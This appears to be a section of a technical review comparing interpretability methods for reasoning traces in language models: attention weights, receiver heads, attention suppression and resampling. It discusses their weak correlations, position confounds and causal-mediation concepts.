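Researchers argued in 2019 over whether attention weights explain a model's output. Part of the difficulty is that a head's output is a weighted sum of vectors, so a token's contribution depends on its vector as well as its weight. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector, $\|\alpha_{i,j} f(\mathbf{x}_j)\|$, where $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ and $f(\mathbf{x}_j)$ is the vector that token $j$ supplies. A token with a weight of 0.6 and a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.06, while a token with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 2 contributes 0.2.

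They tested this on BERT, an early language model from Google. Commas, full stops and the special token that separates passages got large weights but contributed little, because their vectors tended to be short where their weights were large. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for the separator and −0.25 for commas and full stops. It was only −0.06 for all other tokens, so for ordinary words the weights didn't reflect vector length but weren't systematically wrong.

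Attention sinks are tokens that receive a lot of attention but carry little meaning. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) lists the first tokens of the text, strong delimiters and words with little meaning as typical sinks in current language models. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) studied five open models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families and found that the sink's value vector was three to ten times shorter than a typical one in the same head.

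A sink's value vector can affect a head's output even when it is short. According to *Contribution Weights* (2026), the value vectors of sinks point away from those of meaningful tokens. When the researchers set the sink's vector to zero in a Llama model, the outputs of heads that had been producing very little moved towards the direction of the meaningful tokens. They conclude that sinks actively suppress weak, noisy information.

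A sink at the start of the prompt isn't part of any reasoning sentence, so it can't raise a sentence's score. But Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, found sinks inside the reasoning. In a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, apparently the one that Bogdan and colleagues used, certain uninformative tokens behave normally up to layer 22 and then become sinks, which have short value vectors and receive heavy attention from later tokens. One trace had them at tokens 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530. They last 2 to 22 layers.

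These secondary sinks could explain some of what looks like attention to important sentences. Wong and colleagues found them in Qwen models, which the 14-billion-parameter model is built on, but not in the Llama 3.1 family. They also found stronger ones in models with extensive training on reasoning. The receiver-head results differ between the two families in a similar way:

- In the Qwen-based model, receiver heads are more common in late layers. In the Llama-based model there is no such trend.
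- The Qwen-based reasoning model's top 16 heads gave the highest-scoring sentences 1.8 times as much attention as the top heads of its base model, the version without reasoning training. The Llama-based model showed no difference from its base model.

The patterns only coincide, and sinks alone wouldn't obviously explain why planning sentences score higher than calculations in both families. One could test this directly by leaving out the sink tokens, or by weighting each token's attention by the length of its vector, and seeing whether the same sentences still score highest.

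Even a correctly weighted score wouldn't show where the information came from, because by the later layers a token's vectors carry information from earlier text. A head that attends to "So, 66666 is equal to 419,430 in decimal" may be using the result of the ten or so calculations before it, even though those calculations get little attention themselves.

### Two opposing effects of position

A sentence's score also depends on where it stands in the trace. Bogdan and colleagues describe two effects that pull in opposite directions.

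The first is dilution. A token's attention weights sum to one, so the more sentences there are to attend to, the less each gets. In their illustration, two sentences might compete for attention at sentence 20, with 50% each, while ten might compete at sentence 100, with 10% each. Late sentences score lower because they miss the early part of the trace, when fewer sentences compete for attention.

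The second effect, proximity, raises the scores of late sentences. Sentences attend more to recent text, and all the text after a late sentence is close to it. In a trace of 120 sentences, everything after sentence 100 is within 20 sentences of it, while the text after sentence 20 extends up to 100 sentences away.

Dilution alone can give an early sentence nearly twice the score of a late one. If a head spread its attention evenly over all the sentences so far, then in a trace of 120 equally long sentences, sentence 20 would receive an average of about 1.7% of the attention from the later sentences included in its score, and sentence 100 about 0.9%.

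Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that the two effects need not cancel out. Their only correction is to leave out the nearest sentences. They say they found no sign in exploratory analyses that position invalidates their findings, but they still list it as a confounder. Position matters most when comparing types of sentence, because restatements of the problem come early and checks come late. A simple remedy would be to compare each sentence only with others at a similar position, or to subtract the score it would get from a head that spread its attention evenly.

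### Key-focus heads

Kurtosis selects heads that concentrate their attention on a few sentences, regardless of which sentences they are. *ATTNPO* (Nie, Ding and colleagues, 2026) instead selects heads that attend to the right steps, according to a set of labels. It also looks at attention from a different place, the short final solution that a reasoning model writes after its chain of thought. Nie, Ding and colleagues reasoned that some heads must pick out the useful steps while the model writes this solution.

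For head $h$ and reasoning step $s_k$, their score is

$$\mathcal{S}^{h}_{s_k} = \frac{1}{|s_k|}\sum_{m \in \mathcal{F}}\sum_{n \in s_k} a^{h}_{m \to n}$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of tokens in the final solution. This is the total attention from the final solution to the step, divided by the number of tokens in the step.

To find the useful attention heads, Nie and colleagues took 300 mathematics questions that a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model usually gets right. They split the traces at phrases such as "Wait" and "Therefore", had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro label each step as essential, redundant or uncertain, and kept only the steps on which all three agreed. For each head, they then paired every essential step with every redundant step in the same trace and counted how often the essential step had the higher score. For example, a trace with four essential steps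 and three redundant ones has twelve pairs, so a head that orders eleven of them correctly has an accuracy of 92%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Most heads did no better than guessing, but the best head reached 95% accuracy in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 96% in a 7-billion-parameter one. These key-focus heads were mainly in the middle and late layers, and averaging several of them added little. The heads also kept their roles when the researchers trained the models further with a length penalty. Accuracies before and after 1,000 training steps correlated at 0.88 and 0.89.

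The 95% accuracy is high, but it measures agreement with labels that models assigned by reading the text. The three labelling models agreed only moderately before the researchers dropped the disputed steps (Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The researchers deliberately used easy questions because, on hard ones, a detour that looks redundant may lead the model to the answer. A head could also score well in simpler ways. The final solution repeats the main steps of the reasoning, so a head that attends to matching text would attend to those steps. If redundant checks usually come late, a head that attends more to early steps would also score well.

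Nie and colleagues tested the scores by intervention. They took correct traces from a hard mathematics competition, removed either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring 30% of steps, and had the model write a final solution from what was left. Removing the high-scoring steps reduced the chance that at least one of 32 attempts was right, while removing the low-scoring steps had little effect. This is better evidence than the labels, although some high-scoring steps may simply state the answer.

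The scores can also help shorten responses. Training the smaller model with only a length penalty gave an average of 4,046 tokens per response and 62.2% accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks. When Nie and colleagues used key-focus heads to direct the penalty at redundant steps, the average fell to 3,114 tokens and accuracy was 61.8%.

Key-focus heads and receiver heads probably differ in how much they attend to sentences that check earlier work. Receiver heads attend to these sentences more than to most others. Key-focus heads are selected using labels that often mark these sentences as redundant, so the selection favours heads that attend little to them. Both results can be true, because a check may shape the reasoning that follows without adding anything to the final solution. A claim that the model attends to a step is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which heads and which later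 text.

### Attention suppression

Reading attention can't show that a sentence has an effect, so Bogdan and colleagues also intervene. They keep the text of the trace as it is, block all attention from later tokens to one sentence, in every layer and every head, and run the model over the trace again. They then compare the model's predictions for each later token with its original predictions. The effect of sentence $i$ on a later sentence $j$ is

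$$\text{effect}(i \to j) = \frac{1}{|S_j|}\sum_{t \in S_j} \log D_t^{(i)}$$

where $D_t^{(i)}$ is the KL divergence between the model's predictions for token $t$ with and without the block. As with deletion, this takes one pass per sentence and no new text.

In the base-16 trace, this picked out links from the sentence that completes the figure 419,430 to two much later sentences, one introducing a check of the calculations and the other reading "That seems correct." The second link makes sense, because confirming a figure requires comparing it with the earlier one. Receiver-head scores can't show such links because they average over all later sentences.

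Suppression is meant to isolate a sentence's direct effect on a later one. Resampling measures the total effect, since a new sentence changes everything the model writes afterwards. Suppression keeps the sentences in between the same, so their wording can't pass on any change. However, the model's internal representations of those sentences do change, because their tokens can't attend to the blocked sentence either. If sentence 20 depends on sentence 12, blocking sentence 12 alters the vectors at sentence 20 that sentence 43's tokens attend to, so the measured effect of sentence 12 on sentence 43 still includes an indirect effect through sentence 20.

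Bogdan and colleagues state two assumptions, one of which is that the predictions for individual tokens capture what a sentence means. This often fails in small ways. If blocking attention makes "So" less likely and "Therefore" more likely, the divergence rises even though the meaning is the same. A change to the one digit that matters, however, affects only one token out of perhaps twenty.

The other assumption is that blocking attention doesn't make the model behave abnormally. Ordinary training never includes traces with an unreadable sentence in the middle, which the paper lists among its limitations. Some of the measured effect may therefore be a reaction to the gap. The blocked sentence's share of attention also goes to the rest of the text, because the weights still have to sum to one. If a sentence had 20% of a token's attention in some head, that token's other weights in that head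 rise by a quarter.

Unlike blocking attention to a sentence, deleting it also moves all later text closer to the beginning. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) compares the two methods on an empty thinking block, which makes a model answer without reasoning when placed at the start of a response. Blocking all attention to the empty block had almost the same effect as deleting it, and moved the model's predictions 85% to 90% of the way to those it makes in thinking mode, for three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Most of this effect came from a small set of attention heads. The two methods might differ more for a reasoning sentence, because an empty block has no content for later text to use.

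### With or without the logarithm

The logarithm in the formula can reverse the ranking of two sentences. Suppose that a block affects two later sentences of ten tokens each. In the first, the divergence is 2 for one token, say a digit that the model can no longer predict, and 0.001 for the other nine. In the second, it is 0.02 for all ten. Without the logarithm, the averages are about 0.2 and 0.02, so the first sentence seems ten times more affected. With the logarithm, they are about −6.1 and −3.9, so the second seems more affected. The logarithm gives more weight to small changes spread over a whole sentence than the plain average does, and less to a large change in one token. The plain average seems more sensible for mathematics, where the whole result can depend on a single number.

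Wei and colleagues noticed that the paper describes the logarithm but the published code doesn't apply it. They ran both versions on four models, using simple word problems, and measured how much the probability of later text fell when they removed the units each version ranked highest. The version without the logarithm did better for all four models, by about 7% for three and over 60% for Qwen3-8B. Their implementation deletes units instead of blocking attention to them, so the result applies to suppression only if deletion and blocking have similar effects.

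Deletion can also change how the surrounding text divides into tokens, for example when two line breaks merge, so the remaining tokens no longer line up with the originals. Wei and colleagues found that the original matching procedure often failed for this reason and replaced it. Blocking attention avoids the problem because the tokens don't change.

### Blocking attention in a single layer

Suppression and AttriCoT, the deletion method of Wei and colleagues, both need a full pass through the model for every unit they test. Wei and colleagues also tried a version that needs only one full pass. They store the attention weights from that pass, choose one layer, and set all weights on the unit to zero in every head of that layer. They then rescale the remaining weights to sum to one. If $p_j$ is the weight on token $j$, $\mathbf{v}_j$ is its value vector and $U$ is the set of tokens in the unit,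 the new output of a head is

$$\mathbf{a}' = \sum_{j \notin U} \frac{p_j}{1 - \sum_{k \in U} p_k}\,\mathbf{v}_j$$

With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on three units, removing the third leaves 0.625 and 0.375.

To get a prediction from the changed output, they then pass it through a "shallow network" made up of the rest of the same layer and the final stage that turns vectors into token probabilities, skipping all the layers in between. This takes far less computation than a full pass, so they can repeat it for every unit.

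In a real deletion, every later token would have different key and value vectors, because it could no longer use the deleted unit in any layer. The single-layer shortcut keeps the original vectors and misses whatever a sentence contributes through other layers. The best layer was halfway through the Llama-based model and about three-quarters of the way through two Qwen-based ones, so a researcher would have to search for it in each new model. Training the shallow network to imitate the results of real deletions helped in 12 of 20 combinations of model and layer, but improved the best result for only one of the four models. On Wei and colleagues' own benchmark, the method did much worse than deletion, and they describe it as exploratory.

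### Removing the receiver heads

Bogdan and colleagues also tested whether receiver heads matter for reasoning by disabling the 128, 256 or 512 heads with the highest kurtosis. They chose 32 mathematics problems that the 14-billion-parameter model solved between 10% and 90% of the time, and ran each one 16 times. Receiver heads are more common in late layers, so each control condition disabled the same number of other heads in each layer. Layer position therefore can't explain a difference between the conditions.

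With all heads working, accuracy was 64.1%. Disabling 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. The results for larger numbers were:

| Heads disabled (of 1,920) | Receiver heads | Control heads in the same layers |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

At 256 heads, the difference between the two conditions is four percentage points, with confidence intervals about 19 points wide. At 512 it is nearly ten points and statistically significant (p = 0.02). Excluding responses that ran out of space before answering leaves the difference about the same. In some late layers, more than half of the heads counted as receiver heads, so the control condition there had to include some of them. This overlap probably makes the result slightly understate the difference.

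The experiment shows that heads with high kurtosis matter somewhat more than other heads when a quarter of all heads is disabled. Disabling 512 receiver heads lowers accuracy by 36 points, but disabling 512 control heads lowers it by 27, so most of the damage isn't specific to receiver heads. The test also doesn't isolate the heads used to produce the scores, which are the top 16, 32 or 64. Disabling the top 128, which include all of these, had no significant effect on accuracy. The model may be able to do without them because other heads attend to much the same sentences, or because long traces give it many chances to recover from errors, as Bogdan and colleagues suggest.

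The results also leave open whether high-scoring sentences are important. A disabled head can't attend to anything, so accuracy might fall because the head no longer attends to low-scoring sentences or to the prompt. A more informative experiment would keep the heads working and block only their attention to high-scoring sentences, then do the same for an equal number of low-scoring sentences at similar positions. If the scores identify important sentences, blocking attention to the high-scoring ones should reduce accuracy more.

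### When an intervention changes the mechanism

All of the interventions so far assume that the model otherwise works as usual when the researcher changes one thing. Kang, Musker and two colleagues at Brown University tested that assumption in *Schrödinger's CoT* (2026). They had OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B add three-digit numbers step by step, using 256 traces with the same wording but different numbers. To add 111 and 435, for example, a trace first adds 400 to get 511, then continues "511 + 30 = 541".

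They changed a number in the text, such as 511 to 611, and checked whether the model then wrote 641, which follows from the new number, or 541, the original result. The model followed the change 39.3% of the time on average across five kinds of step, but only 21.1% for the second addition, the step in this example. A researcher might conclude that the model mostly ignores its own running total.

Kang and colleagues then recorded attention patterns from 20 other addition problems without changed numbers, and repeated the test while forcing the model to use those patterns as it processed the altered traces. The model now followed the changed number 73.3% of the time. Forcing attention patterns could itself have caused the difference, so they also used patterns from 20 problems that contained a changed number. With those patterns, the model followed the change only 14.7% of the time.

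Altering the number evidently changes where the model attends, which makes the model rely less on that number. In an ordinary trace, the model may use the running total much more than the simple edit suggests.

A further experiment fits this explanation. The researchers changed the model's internal representation of the number at a single layer instead of changing the text. Changes at layers 5 to 19 mostly led to the new result, while earlier or later changes mostly left the original result in place. The researchers interpret this to mean that early layers detect the inconsistency, so a change made after them goes undetected. Changes in the last layers may come too late because the output is already determined.

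This is an argument for reading attention, which leaves the trace and the model unchanged, and a reason for caution about suppressing it. If the model can get a number from another sentence or work it out again from the question, blocking one source may lead it to use another, and the blocked sentence will then seem less important than it was. This extrapolates from the result, since Kang and colleagues altered numbers and did not block sentences.

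The 73.3% was measured with forced attention, which prevents the model from reacting to an error. An unaltered trace has no error to react to, but the forced patterns come from different problems and may tie the model more closely to the written number than its own attention would have. The model can also often do the task without writing anything down, and the effect was clearest for the second addition.

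In Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's study of made-up facts, editing the text changed the answer more often than changing the model's internal activations did, but in the addition task the text edit had the smaller effect. One possible reason is that a false sum conflicts with arithmetic the model can do by itself, whereas a false link in a chain of invented facts conflicts only with the prompt.

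## How far the two kinds of method have been found to agree

Researchers compared attention weights with interventions years before reasoning models appeared, and in text classifiers they often found only a weak relationship between the two. The published correlations for reasoning traces are also weak.

### The earlier dispute over attention

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied models that assign a label to a text, such as whether a review is positive. They compared each word's attention weight with two other measures of its importance. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in the word's vector, and leave-one-out importance measures how much the output changes when the word is removed. Attention correlated only weakly with both.

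Jain and Wallace (2019) constructed very different attention weights that gave nearly the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a trained model might never produce such weights, and that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what one expects of an explanation. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a later account of the dispute, describes a similar result from Serrano and Smith (2019), who found that removing the words with the most attention often changed little, while removing words with little attention sometimes changed the output drastically.

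Explanation methods in general often pick out different inputs for the same prediction, and the people who use them have no settled way to choose between them. Krishna and colleagues (2022) called this "the disagreement problem". Reasoning traces leave even more room for disagreement because a sentence in a trace can affect the answer, the later sentences or both, whereas a word's importance to a classifier is its effect on a single prediction.

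### The main comparison

Bogdan and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the two kinds of method on reasoning traces. They used the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and the 20 mathematics traces from their resampling experiments.

A receiver-head score is one number per sentence, while resampling gives a number for each pair of sentences: how much keeping sentence $S_i$ changes the probability that a later sentence $S_j$ occurs. To get one number per sentence, they took the absolute value for each pair, so that making a later sentence less likely counts as much as making it more likely, and averaged:

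$$r_i = \frac{1}{|L_i|}\sum_{j \in L_i} \big|\,\text{importance}(S_i \to S_j)\,\big|$$

$L_i$ is the set of sentences after sentence $i$, except the nearest four. They ranked the sentences in each trace by $r_i$ and by the receiver-head score from the top 64 heads, calculated Spearman's $\rho$ between the two rankings, and averaged it over the 20 traces. They repeated this with attention suppression in place of resampling. To compare suppression with resampling, they correlated the two methods' scores for individual pairs of sentences.

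| Comparison | What the methods rank | Mean ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver-head score and resampling | Sentences | 0.22 |
| Receiver-head score and attention suppression | Sentences | 0.19 |
| Attention suppression and resampling | Pairs of sentences | 0.20 |
| The same, for sentences fewer than five apart | Pairs of sentences | 0.34 |

The 95% confidence interval is 0.17 to 0.30 for the first correlation and 0.10 to 0.28 for the second. The first was positive in 18 of the 20 traces. If the two scores were unrelated and the traces independent, 18 or more positive results would occur by chance about once in 5,000 tries. Two traces of the same problem aren't fully independent, but the relationship is very probably real for this model and these problems.

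The highest figure, 0.34, covers only pairs of sentences fewer than five sentences apart, so it is not evidence for long-range links, such as the one from sentence 12 to sentence 66 in the base-16 trace. In a trace of 144 sentences, 566 of the 10,296 pairs, or about 5%, are this close together. The receiver-head comparisons leave out exactly the pairs that the 0.34 covers.

All four figures concern effects on later sentences, not on the final answer. Counterfactual importance, which comes from the same rollouts, measures the effect on the answer. A sentence can change much of the later text without changing the answer, so the 0.22 doesn't show how well receiver heads find the sentences that decide the answer.

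### What a correlation of 0.22 amounts to

Squaring 0.22 gives about 0.05, so the ranks from one method account for about 5% of the variance in the ranks from the other. Rough calculations can make this more concrete if we assume that the two sets of scores follow a joint normal distribution, though real scores may not.

The two methods would put a random pair of sentences in the same order about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for unrelated methods. In a trace of 144 sentences, two or three of the 14 sentences with the highest receiver-head scores (the top tenth) would also be in the top 14 by resampling, compared with one or two by chance.

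Real importance scores tend to have a few very high values, so the two methods' overlap on the top sentences could be much higher or lower than a rank correlation over the whole trace suggests. Counting the top sentences that both methods share would be more useful to someone looking for the few that matter most. Sampling noise also lowers the correlation, and correcting for it requires knowing how repeatable each score is.

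### Agreement on kinds of sentence

The methods agree more on which kinds of sentence matter. Bogdan and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the sentences into eight types. Sentences that make a plan or express uncertainty scored high on both resampling and receiver heads. Calculations, the most common type at about a third of all sentences, scored low on both.

The two kinds of method still disagree about sentences that check earlier work. These sentences receive some of the most attention from receiver heads, but their counterfactual importance, measured by resampling, is fairly low. Someone who used only receiver heads would therefore conclude that checking is one of the most influential things the model does, while someone who used only resampling would conclude that it seldom changes the answer.

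The two kinds of method can agree on the averages for each type of sentence while agreeing on almost nothing about individual sentences. The 20 traces contain roughly 2,900 sentences, of which about 450 make plans and 400 express uncertainty. Averaging over so many sentences can reveal a small difference between types, even if the scores within each type vary widely.

Suppose that planning and uncertainty sentences, which together make up 29.5% of the total, score one standard deviation higher than the rest by both methods. Suppose also that within each of the two groups the methods are completely unrelated. If $p$ is the share of sentences in the high-scoring group and $d$ is the gap in standard deviations, the correlation over all sentences is

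$$\frac{p(1-p)\,d^2}{1+p(1-p)\,d^2} = \frac{0.295 \times 0.705}{1 + 0.295 \times 0.705} \approx 0.17$$

This is not far below the observed 0.22. Agreement about types could therefore produce most of the correlation, even if the methods did not agree at all on *which* plans matter. Computing the correlation separately within each type would test this, and the data for it already exist.

### The base-16 trace

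Bogdan and colleagues ran all three methods on a trace about the number of binary digits in 66666, and the results show how much the methods can differ on a single problem. The table lists the sentence with the highest counterfactual importance, the sentences they name as receiving high attention from receiver heads, and the sentences whose suppression had unusually large effects on particular later sentences.

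| Sentence | What the model does there | Method that picks it out |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Decides to recheck its figure of 20 | Attention suppression |
| 13 | Proposes converting the number to decimal | Resampling |
| 20 | Starts to calculate each term | Receiver heads |
| 32 | Arrives at 419,430 | Attention suppression |
| 34 | Recalls the formula for the number of bits | Receiver heads |
| 42 | Remembers that it earlier got 20 | Receiver heads |
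| 43 | Sets the new result, 19, against the old one | Attention suppression |
| 46 | Decides to check its calculations | Receiver heads |
| 59 | Accepts the decimal figure after checking it | Receiver heads |
| 64 | Returns to the argument for 20 | Receiver heads |

No sentence appears under two methods. But the six receiver-head sentences the researchers name are only examples, so sentence 13 may also get a fair amount of attention even though it isn't among them.

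Sentence 13 matters because the trace could easily have gone another way there. The researchers list five replacements, two of which began to convert the number and led to the right answer. The other three led to a wrong answer, though two of them turned to the binary form of individual digits. One of those two gave the first digit as 0110, including the leading zero that explains the problem, and still led to a wrong answer.

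Four of the six receiver-head sentences come after sentence 41, where the turning point has already led the model to 19. They may still have influenced the answer, because rollouts did not end in 19 every time until after sentence 73, and before then the model could still return to 20.

The six sentences also fit the general pattern only loosely. One is a plan and two express uncertainty. The other three recall a formula, start a check and accept a result.

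None of the three sentences that suppression finds influential is on the receiver-head list, though sentence 43 comes right after 42, which is. Bogdan and colleagues note that many of the sentences suppression picks out also receive high attention. Sentences 46 and 59, which are on the receiver-head list, appear in suppression's strongest links, but as the sentences that change when the researchers block attention to sentence 32. This shows that they depend on an earlier sentence, whereas the receiver heads show that later text attends to them.

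The methods partly agree on location. Suppression picks out sentence 12, which comes just before sentence 13. Together, the two sentences form a single change of approach, in which doubt about the answer is followed by a proposal for another way to get it. A comparison that scored short passages instead of single sentences would count this as agreement.

### Agreement about the final answer

A replication on legal reasoning gives the clearest published correlation between attention and the effect on the final answer. *Understanding Reasoning with Thought Anchors and Probes*, by JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz, uses 92 invented criminal cases with ambiguous evidence. In one case, police find 47 grams of cocaine in a man's flat, and he says he bought in bulk for his own use. The model reasons about the case and then answers "guilty" or "innocent". Most of the analysis covers the 18 cases in which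 the model gave each verdict at least three times in ten attempts.

The correlation between the average attention a sentence received and the effect on the verdict of resampling it was 0.23. This figure measures something different from the 0.22 for mathematics, because it uses average attention instead of receiver heads, and effects on the verdict instead of on later sentences. It is also a Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves and not their ranks, so a few extreme sentences can dominate it.

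Recent sentences got the most attention regardless of their effect on the verdict, and most of the sentences with large effects got less attention than average. Apart from a few hand-picked examples, the sentences with large effects didn't get special attention from the sentence that announces the verdict either.

The correlation is also imprecise. JeaniceK and colleagues used 100 rollouts when resampling with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and ten when resampling with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on five cases. They don't state which model the correlation comes from, but the attention map beside it is for the Qwen model. With ten rollouts, the standard error of the share of guilty verdicts can be as high as 16 percentage points. Noise of that size would hide much of any real agreement, and the researchers say the weak correlation may only reflect a lack of data.

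In the legal study, the sentences that changed the verdict were mostly statements of fact, not plans or expressions of uncertainty. Researchers found the agreement about sentence types in mathematics, and it would disappear in other tasks if the important types changed but receiver heads still attended most to the same ones. The legal study doesn't show whether this happens, because it ran resampling and the receiver-head analysis on different models and doesn't report receiver-head scores by type.

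Receiver heads appear to vary with the task. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama-based model, JeaniceK and colleagues found them mainly in layers 19 to 31, the later part of the network. Bogdan and colleagues had found no such concentration in later layers when they tested the same model on mathematics.

JeaniceK and colleagues compared all their methods by eye and saw very little overlap between the sentences each ranked highest. They contrast this with "high correlations" in the original paper, but those correlations were 0.20 for all pairs and 0.34 for neighbouring pairs, so the legal results are closer to the original results than the contrast implies.

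*Thought Anchors vs Attention Anchors*, an interactive web page, puts answer-level scores next to a different attention measure, using rollout data that Bogdan and colleagues released. It starts at the answer and traces attention backwards through the text. If $A_{ij}$ is the attention that token $i$ pays to token $j$, averaged over all layers and heads, the score of token $j$ after $D$ steps is

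$$\text{score}_j = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{answer}} \big(A^D\big)_{ij}$$

With two steps, for example, if the answer gives a token 30% of its attention and that token gives an earlier one 50%, this path adds 0.15 to the earlier token's score. (The printed formula lacks the transpose that this requires. Taken literally, it would give every token before the answer a score of zero.)

In principle this measure suits the question better than a receiver-head score, because it starts from the answer and includes indirect routes. But it is biased towards the start of the text. Attention only goes backwards, and the first token can attend only to itself, so more of the score collects at the start with each step of the calculation. Users can compare the two colourings of a trace by eye, but the page gives no correlation.

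The removal test by Nie and colleagues is more encouraging, because removing the steps that key-focus heads attended to most did more harm than removing those they attended to least. But the test compares large groups of steps, so it could succeed even if the ranking within each group were nearly random. It also measures attention from the final solution, which might predict effects on the answer better than attention from the rest of the trace.

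### Comparing individual heads

*Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) compares attention with causal effects for individual heads in the open model Qwen3-14B, which read hospital discharge summaries and chose diagnosis codes from a list of 5,651. The model writes each code one character at a time, and the first letter selects a broad clinical area, called a chapter. A head's importance is how much the model's preference for that letter falls when the researcher replaces the head's output with its average over the text.

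Saha Roy also measured how strongly each head attends to the lines of the list that belong to the chosen chapter, relative to those lines' share of the text. One head attended to them 9.4 times as strongly as their length would predict. But the most important head attended mostly to the model's own reasoning, not to the list.

Not all the important heads, therefore, attend heavily to the chosen chapter. But both of these heads come from the set with the highest importance, so the contrast between them can't show how attention relates to importance across heads in general. The study also scores heads at the moment of a decision, so its results don't apply directly to sentences.

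The attention of particular heads did matter. One head attended to earlier mentions of a similar code that the model might have chosen instead. Blocking its attention to those mentions removed all of the head's effect on the decision, while blocking its attention to comparable text removed none. Attention can therefore show which text a head uses once the head is known to matter, but Saha Roy still had to intervene to find out how much it matters.

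A second experiment changed attention directly. Saha Roy trained smaller models on the large model's traces, with an extra objective that rewarded them for attending to the same places as the large model at the moments of decision. The comparison models were trained on the same traces without this objective. In two sets of documents, medical coders had marked the passages that justified each code, which made it possible to check whether the important heads attended to the right evidence.

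Retraining the models with the extra objective increased attention to the marked passages but hardly changed the models' dependence on them. On Spanish case reports, the passages received 3.9% of the heads' attention with the objective and 2.0% without it. On discharge summaries, the figures were 2.7% and 1.7%. Deleting the passages weakened the retrained models' preference for the right chapter by only 1.4 percentage points more than in the comparison models on the Spanish reports, and by 0.3 points more on the summaries, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. These differences should have been much larger if attention were a good measure of reliance. However, researchers deliberately trained this attention, so it may be less informative than attention that develops on its own.

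Another way to look for a link is to disable receiver heads. If these heads carry the influence of planning sentences, those sentences should then matter less. In a small test on one mathematics problem, disabling 20 receiver heads instead roughly doubled the counterfactual importance of planning sentences and lowered that of calculations, while disabling 20 random heads lowered the importance of most sentence types. However, the test used only 12 rollouts. With so few, the standard error of an answer's share can be 14 percentage points, so the doubling could easily be noise.

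### Converging evidence or weak agreement?

Bogdan and colleagues argue that their results converge, because all three methods point to sentences that organise the reasoning instead of sentences that carry it out. They acknowledge that the correlation of 0.22 is weak to moderate, but emphasise that nearly every trace shows the same trend and that reading attention weights takes little compute.

That is reasonable evidence of a real association, but it does not justify using one method as a substitute for the other. Suppose a researcher resamples only the third of sentences with the highest receiver-head scores, which saves two-thirds of the rollouts. With a correlation of 0.22 and the same normal distribution as before, this would catch about half of the sentences that rank in the top tenth by resampling, while picking a third of sentences at random would catch a third of them.

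Some researchers already identify influential sentences by receiver-head scores alone, as in *Hiding in Plain Sight*. Under the assumptions above, fewer than one in five sentences in the top tenth by receiver-head score would also be in the top tenth by resampling.

Bogdan and colleagues also describe their methods as complementary, and the base-16 trace supports this. Resampling finds the sentence where the model changes course, receiver heads find the sentences that open or close a stage of the work, and suppression finds links between particular sentences. But this undercuts the claim of convergence, because methods that find different things can supplement each other's results but can't confirm them.

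The two interventions, suppression and resampling, correlate with each other at only 0.20, about the same as receiver heads do with either. If attention alone were causing the disagreement, the interventions should agree with each other much better than either does with attention. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because scores for single pairs are noisier than averages over many pairs. Still, they give little reason to attribute the disagreement to attention alone, so the few per cent of variance it shares with the interventions doesn't show that it is uninformative.

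## Why the methods disagree, and the tests that tell the reasons apart

The correlation of 0.20 between attention suppression and resampling could mean that one method is faulty, or that each correctly measures something different. Bogdan and colleagues prefer the second explanation, and call the correlation substantial given that the methods capture partly different aspects of causality and that resampling is noisy. This explanation may be right, but it needs separate evidence because it would fit a correlation of 0.05 equally well.

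A method's estimand is the exact quantity it is meant to estimate. An estimand for step importance must specify what happens to the step, what happens to the rest of the trace, and which outcome is measured. Resampling and suppression differ on all three, so even accurate estimates can rank the same steps differently. Reading attention weights involves no intervention, so it estimates a causal effect only if larger weights correspond to larger influence.

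### Total and direct effects

Suppose that in one trace, step *A* is a plan to convert a number to decimal, step *B* is the formula for the conversion, and *C* is the final answer. The plan can affect the answer by two routes:

$$A \rightarrow B \rightarrow C \qquad \text{and} \qquad A \rightarrow C$$

The total effect of the plan is the change in the answer when the researcher removes the plan and lets the model write the formula or not, as it would. The direct effect is the change when the researcher removes the plan but holds the formula fixed. If $Y=1$ means a correct answer, 1 and 0 mean that a step is present or absent, and $do(\cdot)$ means that the researcher sets something by intervention, then

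$$\text{total} = P(Y{=}1 \mid do(A{=}1)) - P(Y{=}1 \mid do(A{=}0))$$

$$\text{direct}(b) = P(Y{=}1 \mid do(A{=}1, B{=}b)) - P(Y{=}1 \mid do(A{=}0, B{=}b))$$

Suppose the model writes the formula 90% of the time with the plan and 20% of the time without it, and that its accuracy is as follows:

| | Formula present | Formula absent |
|---|---|---|
| Plan present | 95% | 50% |
| Plan absent | 93% | 30% |

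With the plan, overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5%. Without it, accuracy is 0.2 × 93% + 0.8 × 30% = 42.6%. The total effect of the plan is therefore about 48 percentage points. The direct effect depends on whether the researcher holds the formula present or absent, and is 2 points if it is present and 20 points if it is absent. A method that keeps the original trace, formula included, estimates the 2-point effect.

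Causal mediation analysis, the branch of statistics that separates such routes, can avoid choosing one fixed value. The natural direct effect is the change from adding the plan while the formula appears only as often as it would without the plan. The natural indirect effect is the change from making the formula appear as often as it would with the plan, while leaving the plan out. Here the direct effect is 16.4 points and the indirect effect is 44.1. They add up to more than the total effect of 47.9 points because the plan and the formula can partly replace each other.

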